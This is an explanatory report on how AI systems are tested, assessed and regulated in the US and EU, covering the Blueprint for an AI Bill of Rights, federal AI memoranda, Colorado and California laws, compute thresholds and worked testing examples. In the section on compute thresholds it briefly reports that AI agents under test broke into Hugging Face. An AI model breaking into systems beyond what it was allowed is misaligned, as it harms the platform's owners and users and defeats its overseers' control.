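# Pre-deployment testing, independent evaluation and algorithmic impact assessment of AI systems

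## The three tools and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Governments and companies have three main ways of checking an AI system. Pre-deployment testing measures how the system performs, and how it fails, before anyone uses it. An algorithmic impact assessment documents the system's purpose, data, test results and likely effects on people, and the steps taken to reduce harm. Independent evaluation is an examination by people who did not build the system and do not gain if it passes. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) recommended all three, and officials have since adopted, narrowed or dropped parts of it.

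These checks apply to two kinds of system. Decision systems make or guide decisions about individuals, for example in hiring, credit, benefits or health care. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. The basic ideas are easiest to see in a decision system.

### A system that ranks job applicants

For example, an employer might receive 2,000 applications for similar jobs and buy software to score and rank them. Recruiters then read only the top 100. The company that built the software is the developer, and the employer, who uses it on people, is the deployer.

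To build the ranker, the developer collects past applications and their outcomes, such as whether the applicant got the job. Training adjusts a set of numbers, the model weights, until the scores computed from the old applications match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The source code is the human-readable program that runs the training and later computes the scores. An algorithm description is a document stating what the system predicts, from which inputs, by which method, and how the deployer uses the result.

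In the simplest kind of ranker the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the application, such as years of experience, or 1 if a certain word appears in the résumé and 0 if it does not. Each w is a weight. The source code contains the instruction to multiply and add, but the weights come from the data. Suppose training has produced a weight of 0.4 for each year of experience and −0.8 for the word "women's". An applicant with five years' experience scores 2.0. An otherwise identical applicant who mentions captaining a women's football team scores 1.2, a loss equal to two years of experience. Another employer could run the same program with weights from different records and have no penalty for the word. No programmer wrote the penalty, so reading the source code would not reveal it.

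The Blueprint lists a very similar real case, in which a hiring tool trained on data reflecting a company's mostly male workforce marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

If a system is a weighted sum of twenty inputs, anyone who has the weights can easily spot the penalty. A large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them correspond to a word or rule that a person could name, so even someone with a complete copy cannot predict what the model will do by reading its weights. An evaluator can instead run the system on pairs of résumés that differ in a single word and compare the scores.

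Another test compares outcomes. If the 2,000 applicants are half women and half men, and the top 100 contains 38 women and 62 men, the selection rates are 3.8 and 6.2 per cent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.61. This ratio is not enough to decide whether the employer should use the ranker. The impact assessment must also record what the ranker is for, whose records trained it, where the gap comes from, whether another model would have narrowed it, and why the employer went ahead or gave up. Without test results, the assessment is little more than a statement of good intentions. Because the people who run the tests and write the assessment often want the product to go into use, an independent evaluator then repeats the tests, checks whether the test applicants resemble the real ones, and looks for failures that the assessment leaves out.

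*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, found practitioners using "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to provoke bad outputs) interchangeably. Bogen sorts these activities by the breadth of the question and the examiner's independence from the developer. An open search for any harm the ranker might do is at the broad end, and the impact ratio is at the narrow end. Independence depends on who chooses the systems and questions to examine, and who decides whether to publish the findings. Breadth and independence can conflict, because a developer's own staff have access that outsiders lack, while outsiders can pursue questions the developer would rather avoid.

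Bogen also advises evaluators to decide in advance what result would count as a problem. Otherwise, an employer who sees a result of 0.61 can set the threshold at 0.60 so that the result doesn't count as one.

### What the Blueprint recommends

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published the Blueprint in October 2022 after a year of panels, listening sessions and written submissions. The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. A technical companion, which makes up most of the document, turns each principle into detailed expectations. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, three officials who led the work, suggested in their launch post that project managers use it as a checklist and that policymakers write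 its measures into law.

The Blueprint uses a two-part test for scope. It covers any system that is automated and has "the potential to meaningfully impact the American public's rights, opportunities, or access" to essential resources and services. The office defined an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or aid decisions, excluding only passive infrastructure such as web hosting. The definition therefore covers a weighted sum as well as a neural network. Only the word "meaningfully" narrows the scope much, and the office gave no threshold for it. The applicant ranker is clearly covered because the appendix lists hiring algorithms. The office also wanted extra safeguards in "sensitive domains", which include employment, health, education, criminal justice and personal finance.

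#### Testing

The testing provisions come under "Safe and Effective Systems". The office called for extensive automated and manual testing before deployment, under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. Testers should take account of the people who work with the system as well as the technology. For the ranker, this means studying what recruiters do with the list. If they never scroll past the first 30 names, a test of the top 100 will count names they never see. Each new deployment may need new testing, and in sensitive domains nobody should assume that a result from one place or use carries over to another. For example, good results on applications for nursing posts would not show that the ranker works for warehouse jobs.

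Under the Blueprint, the deployer should compare the system after testing with whatever it would replace. Existing human performance is the baseline that the system must meet before deployment and throughout its use. This baseline is sensible because a ranker's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it does better than a recruiter. The deployer should also be able to decide not to deploy the system. The office set no sample sizes, error limits or pass marks, and left those to sector-specific standards.

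These provisions are written for testers who know where the system will be used and what it will replace. An employer knows this about a ranker, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly does not. The Blueprint came out about eight weeks before ChatGPT, so it contains little on how to test a model whose users will find thousands of uses for it.

#### The impact assessment

The impact assessment belongs to the second principle, "Algorithmic Discrimination Protections", and relies on further tests for disparities between groups. The office wanted testers to use a broad set of measures, including how accurate the system is for each group and how often it selects people from each. Another measure, calibration, is whether a score means the same thing for everyone. For example, the ranker is calibrated between women and men if those with equal scores do the job equally well. Where a disparity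 appears, the deployer should document it and justify any continued use. Developers should try several models and pick the one with the least adverse impact, and if they cannot reduce a disparity enough, they should reconsider using the system.

The assessment should then report at least the following:

- the results of any consultation with the people affected
- equity assessments from the design stage
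- accessibility design and testing, for people with disabilities
- the results of disparity testing, and any disparities that remain
- what the developer or deployer did to reduce them

It should also specify who performs the assessment, who evaluates the system and how corrections are made. The office wanted it to be written in plain language, machine-readable, and public "whenever possible".

That list omits purpose, training data and overall error rates. They appear in a separate report under "Safe and Effective Systems", which also covers risk management, monitoring and the results of independent evaluations. Anyone who uses the Blueprint as a template needs both lists, because an employer who followed only the "algorithmic impact assessment" list could produce a document that looks complete but doesn't explain what the ranker predicts.

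#### Independent evaluation and source code

The office's examples of independent evaluators were researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, inspectors general and third-party auditors. The inclusion of journalists is striking because they answer to neither the developer nor the state and work in order to publish. The office said all these evaluators should be able to examine the system and samples of its data, provided their access is "consistent with privacy, security, law, or regulation (including, e.g., intellectual property law)".

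Under the Blueprint, developers should provide this access promptly and to the deployment-ready version, so that evaluators do not spend months on a prototype. It should be "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system", and the developer should not be able to withdraw it "without reasonable and verified justification", which protects evaluators who find something embarrassing.

The Blueprint is less clear about how much an evaluator would see. The only technical route that the office mentioned is an application programming interface, through which outside software sends inputs and receives outputs. An evaluator with only this interface could run the paired résumés but could not inspect the weights. A developer who regards the weights as a trade secret could point to the intellectual-property condition, offer only the interface, and say that this satisfies the Blueprint. An evaluator could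 reply that an interface is not "the full system". The text supports both readings and does not assign anyone to decide between them.

The Blueprint mentions source code much later, under the fifth principle and only for sensitive domains. The office wrote that designers, developers and deployers "should consider limited waivers of confidentiality", including for trade secrets, where meaningful oversight requires them. During legal discovery, when each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence to the other, that oversight should include access to source code, documentation and "related data", "subject to effective confidentiality or court orders". A rejected applicant who sued the employer might therefore see the code under a protective order, but the provision doesn't cover an applicant who hasn't sued.

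The passage does not mention model weights. An applicant's expert who received only the ranker's source code would see the instruction to multiply and add, but not the penalty on "women's". "Related data" could be read to include the weights, but a careful lawyer would ask for them explicitly. The office partly addressed this problem by recommending that systems in sensitive domains use fully transparent models, which people can understand by examining them directly.

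### Status, criticism and influence

According to its disclaimer, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and it creates no right that a person could enforce in court. The disclaimer also states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and national security work.

Criticism came from opposite sides. WRAL TechWire reported that the US Chamber of Commerce warned the document "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage", and that the magazine WIRED called it "toothless" against large technology companies. The document was not binding, so the two criticisms can hardly both be right, although a business lobby might reasonably have worried about what legislators would copy from it. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* objected that self-regulation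 expects too much of companies that profit from keeping their systems opaque, and described the exemption for law enforcement as perhaps the greatest limitation. In its *Comment on Release of White House Blueprint*, the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the principles but wanted enforcement and no exemptions, arguing that harms in policing and national security are well documented and fall hardest on marginalised groups.

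Alex Engler responded to the criticism that the Blueprint lacked enforcement power in Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, published in November 2022. Engler argued that an advisory office was never going to have that power, and that enforcement would come from agencies with their own powers. Work was already under way on hiring software, credit denials, health care and property valuation. Engler agreed with the critics about policing, having found almost no regulation of federal law enforcement's extensive use of AI.

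This defence depends on what the agencies did next. A year after the Blueprint was published, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold began searching the public records of the 15 federal departments for *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024). Five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but much of that work grew out of earlier efforts or responded to executive orders, which departments must follow. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, had published its own playbook on trustworthy AI in September 2021. Lage and colleagues judged the Blueprint's effect on departments "limited to non-existent", but acknowledged that officials have little reason to credit a white paper in their records and that tracing its influence properly would require interviews.

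The study examined the Blueprint just before its most consequential use. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, in which the White House committed to building on earlier steps, including the Blueprint. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the management of federal agencies, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The office issued the resulting memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024, and unlike the Blueprint, it was binding on agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) prints the memorandum's testing paragraph beside the Blueprint's, and several phrases match word for word. Friedler worked on both documents, so this is an insider's account, but any reader can check the matching text.

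The changes from the Blueprint to the memorandum matter more to someone carrying out a test. The Blueprint treated not deploying a system as an option, but the memorandum instructed agencies not to use AI unless test results showed that it would deliver its benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced. The memorandum also covered testing without access to the source code, models or data, which the Blueprint's testing paragraph had not addressed. An agency in that position had to either query the service and observe the outputs or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. With the second method, the vendor tests its own product. The memorandum's testing paragraph dropped human performance as the baseline, though the required impact assessment still had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

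President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and in April the Office of Management and Budget replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which directs agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact AI". Friedler and Selbst found that the new memorandum kept pre-deployment testing, impact assessments with independent review, and the rule that an agency must stop using a system that does not comply. It dropped the duties to notify people harmed by a decision and to maintain ways of opting out. It also removed the words "equity" and "bias" and narrowed the provisions on discrimination towards what is already illegal.

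The Biden memorandum's binding requirements did not guarantee serious assessments, even under the administration that wrote them. In the inventories that agencies compiled under the memorandum, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 145 uses affecting rights or safety and had extensions for almost all of them, though Friedler and Selbst found its finished evaluations thorough. The Department of Justice listed 140 such uses and took no extensions, but it entered "None" under key risks for every system in use that it had to assess, including gunshot detection and biometric identification, which both have well-documented errors.

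The Blueprint is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website, where a banner on Nelson and colleagues' launch post describes the material as historical and "frozen in time". M-25-21, which is still in force and descends from the Blueprint, covers only AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others run on their behalf. It does not cover a private employer's system for ranking job applicants, so any duty to test that system has to come from other law.

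## Which AI systems have to be tested or assessed

No law in the United States or the European Union requires testing or assessment of every AI system. Each duty has a trigger, meaning the conditions that bring a system under the rule. For decision systems the trigger is usually the use, such as filtering job applications or stopping a benefit. For frontier models it is usually the amount of computing that went into training. Five questions settle whether a duty applies to a particular system:

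1. What does the system do? It may decide or influence a decision about a person, control something that could injure someone, or be a general-purpose model with no fixed use.
2. Who uses it: a federal agency, another public body or a private company?
3. Where does the developer sell it, where does the deployer use it, and where do the people it affects live?
4. How large is the developer, and how much computing did the training take?
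5. When did the system first go on sale or into use, and has its design changed since?

Several rules can apply at once, and an exemption from one has no effect on the others.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

A federal agency starts with the definition of high-impact AI in M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, sensitive government assets, or access to things like jobs, housing, credit and public services.

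The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, deciding benefits claims, forecasting crime, identifying people by their faces or fingerprints, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

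Even a simple system can count as AI. The applicant ranker's weighted sum counts because its weights come from training. The definition excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, such as a points table that an official wrote by hand. The Blueprint would have covered both the ranker and the points table.

The memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its minimum practices. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and people can opt in or out where possible. After a written risk assessment, the officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it each year, and the agency must publish a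 summary.

The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer a broader waiver power. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a directive in effect since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers never expire and require no independent review or notice to Congress or the public. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 still formally bind the department. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that a competent officer could explain away any conflict.

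#### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn four others. NASA reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that the independent review had not been finished. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was then using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identity against a biometric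 database.

The Department of Justice's entries under the Biden memorandum showed that a completed field is weak evidence of a good test. Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records-management system. These may be fair corrections, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. But the agency that would have to do the testing also decides whether it is required, which may be why waivers are so rare. One of the few that FedScoop found was unnecessary, because it covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the Department of Energy had already classed as not high-impact.

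#### When a person makes the final decision

The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation in hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) describes an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency. The office advised that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, even though M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening. It argued that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI output is not a principal basis for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool's summary or recommendation will strongly influence who gets the job, yet the tool would escape the safeguards.

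The office's argument fails for the applicant ranker. Recruiters may well review the top 100 applications independently, but nobody reviews the other 1,900. The ranking is the only basis for rejecting those applicants, so even by the office's own reasoning, an agency that used the ranker this way should treat it as high-impact.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main testing and documentation requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits or biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires a third party to assess that product.

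A developer can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class by concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm. The developer must document that assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people, so most software for scoring applicants remains high-risk.

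The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing the cost of compliance. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have started.

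The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. Machinery now falls under a separate regime, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

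Developers of existing systems gain the most from the delay. The duties apply to a system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one copy was lawfully sold before that date, later copies of the same type and model are exempt on the same condition. A developer that first sells a system for ranking job applicants in November 2027, and makes no significant changes to its design, could keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

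A system's classification does not depend on the developer's size. A recruitment tool is high-risk whether a ten-person company or a multinational sells it, although smaller companies can use a simpler quality-management system and face lower limits on fines.

### Colorado's repealed impact assessments

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute, SB 24-205, in 2024. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes and complete impact assessments to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before any of those duties took effect.

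The main arguments for repeal were cost and complexity. Governor Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" even when signing the 2024 law, and later set up a working group to revise it. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, industry pushed back extensively, and the AI company xAI sued in federal court to block enforcement. The state attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the law while the court considered the request. Both houses then passed the replacement by large majorities.

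SB 26-189 applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The system must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people. This threshold is lower than "principal basis", because it covers a system even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The law protects job applicants who live in Colorado and people elsewhere who apply for opportunities there. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, and it largely exempts health-care organisations that federal privacy law already covers.

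For decisions made from 1 January 2027, deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers must give deployers documentation covering intended uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI had signalled that it would file a new request for an injunction, which could delay the start.

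A rejected applicant may find these rights more useful than an assessment in a company's files. If the ranker marked down an application because it misread an employment date, a correction might change the result. But a woman who asks why the ranker rejected her cannot learn from her own file that it selects women at 0.61 times the rate of men. That requires comparing the outcomes of all applicants, which SB 26-189 does not require anyone to do. The developer must disclose the risks it knows about, but a developer that has never tested for a gap between groups has none to report. State discrimination law still applies, and the new statute divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A lawsuit could therefore force the comparison, but only after the ranker had already rejected people.

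### Computing and revenue thresholds for frontier models

A general-purpose model has no single use that a law could list, so California legislators instead set thresholds for computing and revenue in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions or multiplications). A large frontier developer is a developer of such a model that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

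The operations in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as those in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. A common estimate for pretraining is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, just under the threshold. If the developer then uses another 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which also count, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the model is a frontier model.

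Ziosi (2026) noted in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both states use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and Illinois also requires an audit. Small differences in what each state counts towards these totals could determine whether a developer close to either threshold is covered. Crossing the thresholds does not trigger a fixed set of tests. The California approach leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, with government bodies able to check.

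An earlier draft of California's law would have covered more companies. A California Assembly analysis records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), another law firm's guide, says the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, but cannot impose them.

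### Weaknesses of the two kinds of trigger

A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. If the law instead applied to models with dangerous capabilities, someone would have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better training methods make it rougher. For example, a model might take 3 × 10²⁶ operations with last year's methods and a tenth as many with a new one. The developer could then build an equally capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it.

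In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation.

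The word "most" in the disclosure means that Anthropic's largest models could have crossed the threshold, as a commenter noted under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training, so the shortfall does not come from leaving them out.

Anthropic supported SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold would cover the model in the example above, at 3 × 10²⁵, but another fourfold reduction in compute would put the model below it.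 Any fixed threshold will need regular revision, which California has left to its legislature.

The disclosure also showed that training totals are hard to verify. Developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator who relies on public estimates could therefore misjudge whether a model meets the threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some critics also worry that fixed thresholds create a regulatory cliff. A company just below one has a reason to stay there. The revenue threshold lets a new company with little income and a very capable model avoid most of the duties.

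One alternative is to measure the model itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discussed pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It would reflect better pretraining methods as well as more computing. But it would miss much of what makes recent models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considered it as a way for companies to pace their own development and saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

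A trigger based on use follows the harm more closely than one based on training compute, since a rejected applicant is worse off whether the ranker took 10⁹ operations to train or 10²⁶. But it depends on how interested parties describe the system. Federal agencies decide whether their own system's output is a principal basis for a decision, and under the EU amendment the developer determines whether a component has a safety purpose. Descriptions also go out of date. An employer may buy a chatbot for drafting emails, and a year later recruiters may be using it to compare candidates, with no new purchase or installation to prompt a review.

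The use trigger misses a model that can break into computer systems if it has no listed use, and the computing trigger misses nearly every system that makes decisions about individuals, so neither can replace the other.

### Three systems classified

**A private employer uses an applicant ranker** to hire in Colorado and Germany. M-25-21 does not apply, because no federal agency is involved, and the ranker is far too small to fall under the frontier laws. For decisions from January 2027, Colorado's new statute requires the employer to give notices, explanations and a chance of human review, but it doesn't require testing or an impact assessment. In Germany, recruitment is a listed use, so the ranker is high-risk from 2 December 2027, unless the developer put it on the EU market before then and has not significantly changed its design. If the employer also recruits in New York City, city law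 requires a yearly bias audit of such tools.

**A federal agency's fraud detector.** The system scores benefits claims, and the agency suspends payment when a score is high. The system is high-impact because fraud detection in government services is on the M-25-21 list and the score alone triggers the suspension. The agency must test it and complete an impact assessment before using it. If investigators instead examined each flagged claim afresh before suspending payment, the agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for the decision, but it would have to put the argument in writing and publish a summary. The amount of computing makes no difference in either case.

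Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company meets the revenue test in California, New York and Illinois, but the model falls just below the compute threshold for a frontier model in all three states. The company may still have duties there because of a larger model it has trained. If it offers the smaller model in the EU, the AI Act's evaluation duties for models with systemic risk presumptively apply, because the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If a Colorado employer uses the model to rank 2,000 applicants, the employer becomes the deployer of a covered decision system and owes those applicants notices and explanations. The model's developer owes the employer documentation under SB 26-189 only if the developer actually knows about this use.

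## Testing a decision system before it is used

A test of a decision system compares it with the process it would replace, on people like those it will affect, before anyone's job application or benefit depends on it. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the intended use, how well the existing process performs, and the result that would stop deployment.
2. Obtain test data from the population concerned.
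3. Measure accuracy and error rates, overall and for each group.
4. Test the system together with the people who will use it.
5. Run a limited trial and compare all the results with the plan.

### The testing duty in M-25-21

For high-impact AI, Vought directed US federal agencies in M-25-21 to develop pre-deployment testing and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and to identify the benefits they expect. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test the AI another way, such as by querying the service. The Biden memorandum also required this.

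The memorandum does not define "real-world conditions". The phrase appears once, in procurement advice that encourages agencies to test the AI they buy under such conditions where practicable. The same advice covers vendors who train a system on the test data, which makes the system perform better in the test than it will in use.

An agency therefore has to write its own definition. For a fraud detector that scores benefits claims, a reasonable definition would be recent claims, with the usual blank fields and late paperwork, handled by caseworkers with a normal workload. The agency must also choose its own sample size, error limits and measure of disparity, because the memorandum doesn't specify them. The comparison with the existing process belongs in the impact assessment.

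The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) learns little from its yearly inventory about how agencies test their AI systems. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a multiple-choice question on whether the agency tested a high-impact system before deployment. Agencies also describe the data they used to train or evaluate the system, but the form has no field for test results. An agency could answer yes after trying forty claims in an afternoon or after running a six-month trial.

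### The plan

The plan starts by stating specifically what the system will be used for. For the applicant ranker, the statement might be "choose 100 of about 2,000 warehouse job applications for recruiters to read". A statement such as "support hiring" is too vague to test.

The plan must also state which outcome the system predicts and explain why it is the right one. Developers often settle for whatever outcome their records contain, and greater accuracy does not correct a poor choice. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described a company that installed AI cameras in delivery vans to score its drivers' safety habits. The cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A widely used health-care algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it. A ranker trained on past hiring decisions predicts whom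 recruiters used to choose rather than who can do the job.

Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question for any screening tool under the 1964 Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

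The tester next measures the baseline, which is the recruiters' own performance. Both the recruiters and the ranker need to be judged against an outside standard, such as supervisors' ratings after six months or the judgement of a panel that sees neither the ranker's score nor the recruiter's decision. If the tester instead treats past hiring decisions as the correct answers, the recruiters score 100 per cent by definition, and every departure by the ranker counts as an error, even where the ranker was right.

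The plan should state what result would stop deployment. For example, the employer might decide not to use the ranker if it misses more suitable applicants than the recruiters do, or if its miss rate is more than five percentage points higher for suitable women than for suitable men. An employer would have to justify the limits it chose. The plan should also specify in advance which groups and measures the tester will compare, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the system treats everyone alike.

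### Test data

The test data should come from the people the system will judge, and the developer must keep it out of training. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film recommender that has learned only from adults and suggests unsuitable films to children. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it processes in use. It can occur, for example, when a ranking system trained on nursing posts is used for warehouse jobs.

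Even a representative sample can contain too few people from a small group. If 4 per cent of applicants use a screen reader, a random sample of 500 applications will include about 20 from screen reader users. The tester should collect more applications from this group and weight the results when calculating overall figures.

Records of past decisions also lack outcomes for the cases that were turned away or never examined. An employer knows how the people it hired turned out, but not how those it rejected would have done. An agency finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. If it investigated one district twice as often as another, its records will show more fraud there even if fraud is equally common in both, and a system trained and tested on those records will appear to be right when it rates that district as riskier. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy cited a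 policing algorithm with this fault, which repeatedly sent officers to neighbourhoods they already visited, whether or not those had the most crime. Breaking this feedback loop requires examining a random sample of cases, including ones that the old process would have ignored.

Demographic data are often missing. Employers may never have asked for them, and many applicants decline to answer. Some testers infer sex from first names, or ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Some of these guesses are wrong, and random errors make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real gap can be larger than the measured one. A voluntary survey of a sample of applicants is usually better, if the tester reports how many declined. The Blueprint recommended keeping such data separate from the data that the system uses.

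Testers still need to measure the ranker's effect on men and women after sex is removed from its inputs. The word "women's" would still reveal the sex of many applicants, and a gap in employment or the name of a college might too. Testers can look for such proxies by checking which inputs correlate with group membership.

### Accuracy and error rates

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is a poor measure of performance when the thing the system looks for is rare. If an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, a detector that never flags anything is 98 per cent accurate, even though it misses all 200.

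Two error rates are more informative. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims it misses. For the ranker, a positive is an applicant it puts forward, so a false negative is a suitable applicant whom nobody considers.

Suppose caseworkers now flag 600 of the 10,000 claims, and 100 of those flagged are fraudulent. They miss the other 100 fraudulent claims, so their false negative rate is 50 per cent. They also flag 500 of the 9,800 honest claims, a false positive rate of 5.1 per cent. The detector, also set to flag 600 claims, finds 130 fraudulent ones. Its false negative rate is 35 per cent and its false positive rate is 4.8 per cent, both lower than the caseworkers' rates. The comparison is fair because both flag the same number of claims, and any detector can miss less fraud by flagging more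 claims.

It is hard to establish that 200 claims were fraudulent, because investigators would have to examine a random sample of unflagged claims, and fraud among those is rare. If they examined 500 and found five fraudulent ones, the system could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 30 to 220 among all 9,400 unflagged claims. A tester who reports a false negative rate should therefore say how many unflagged cases were checked.

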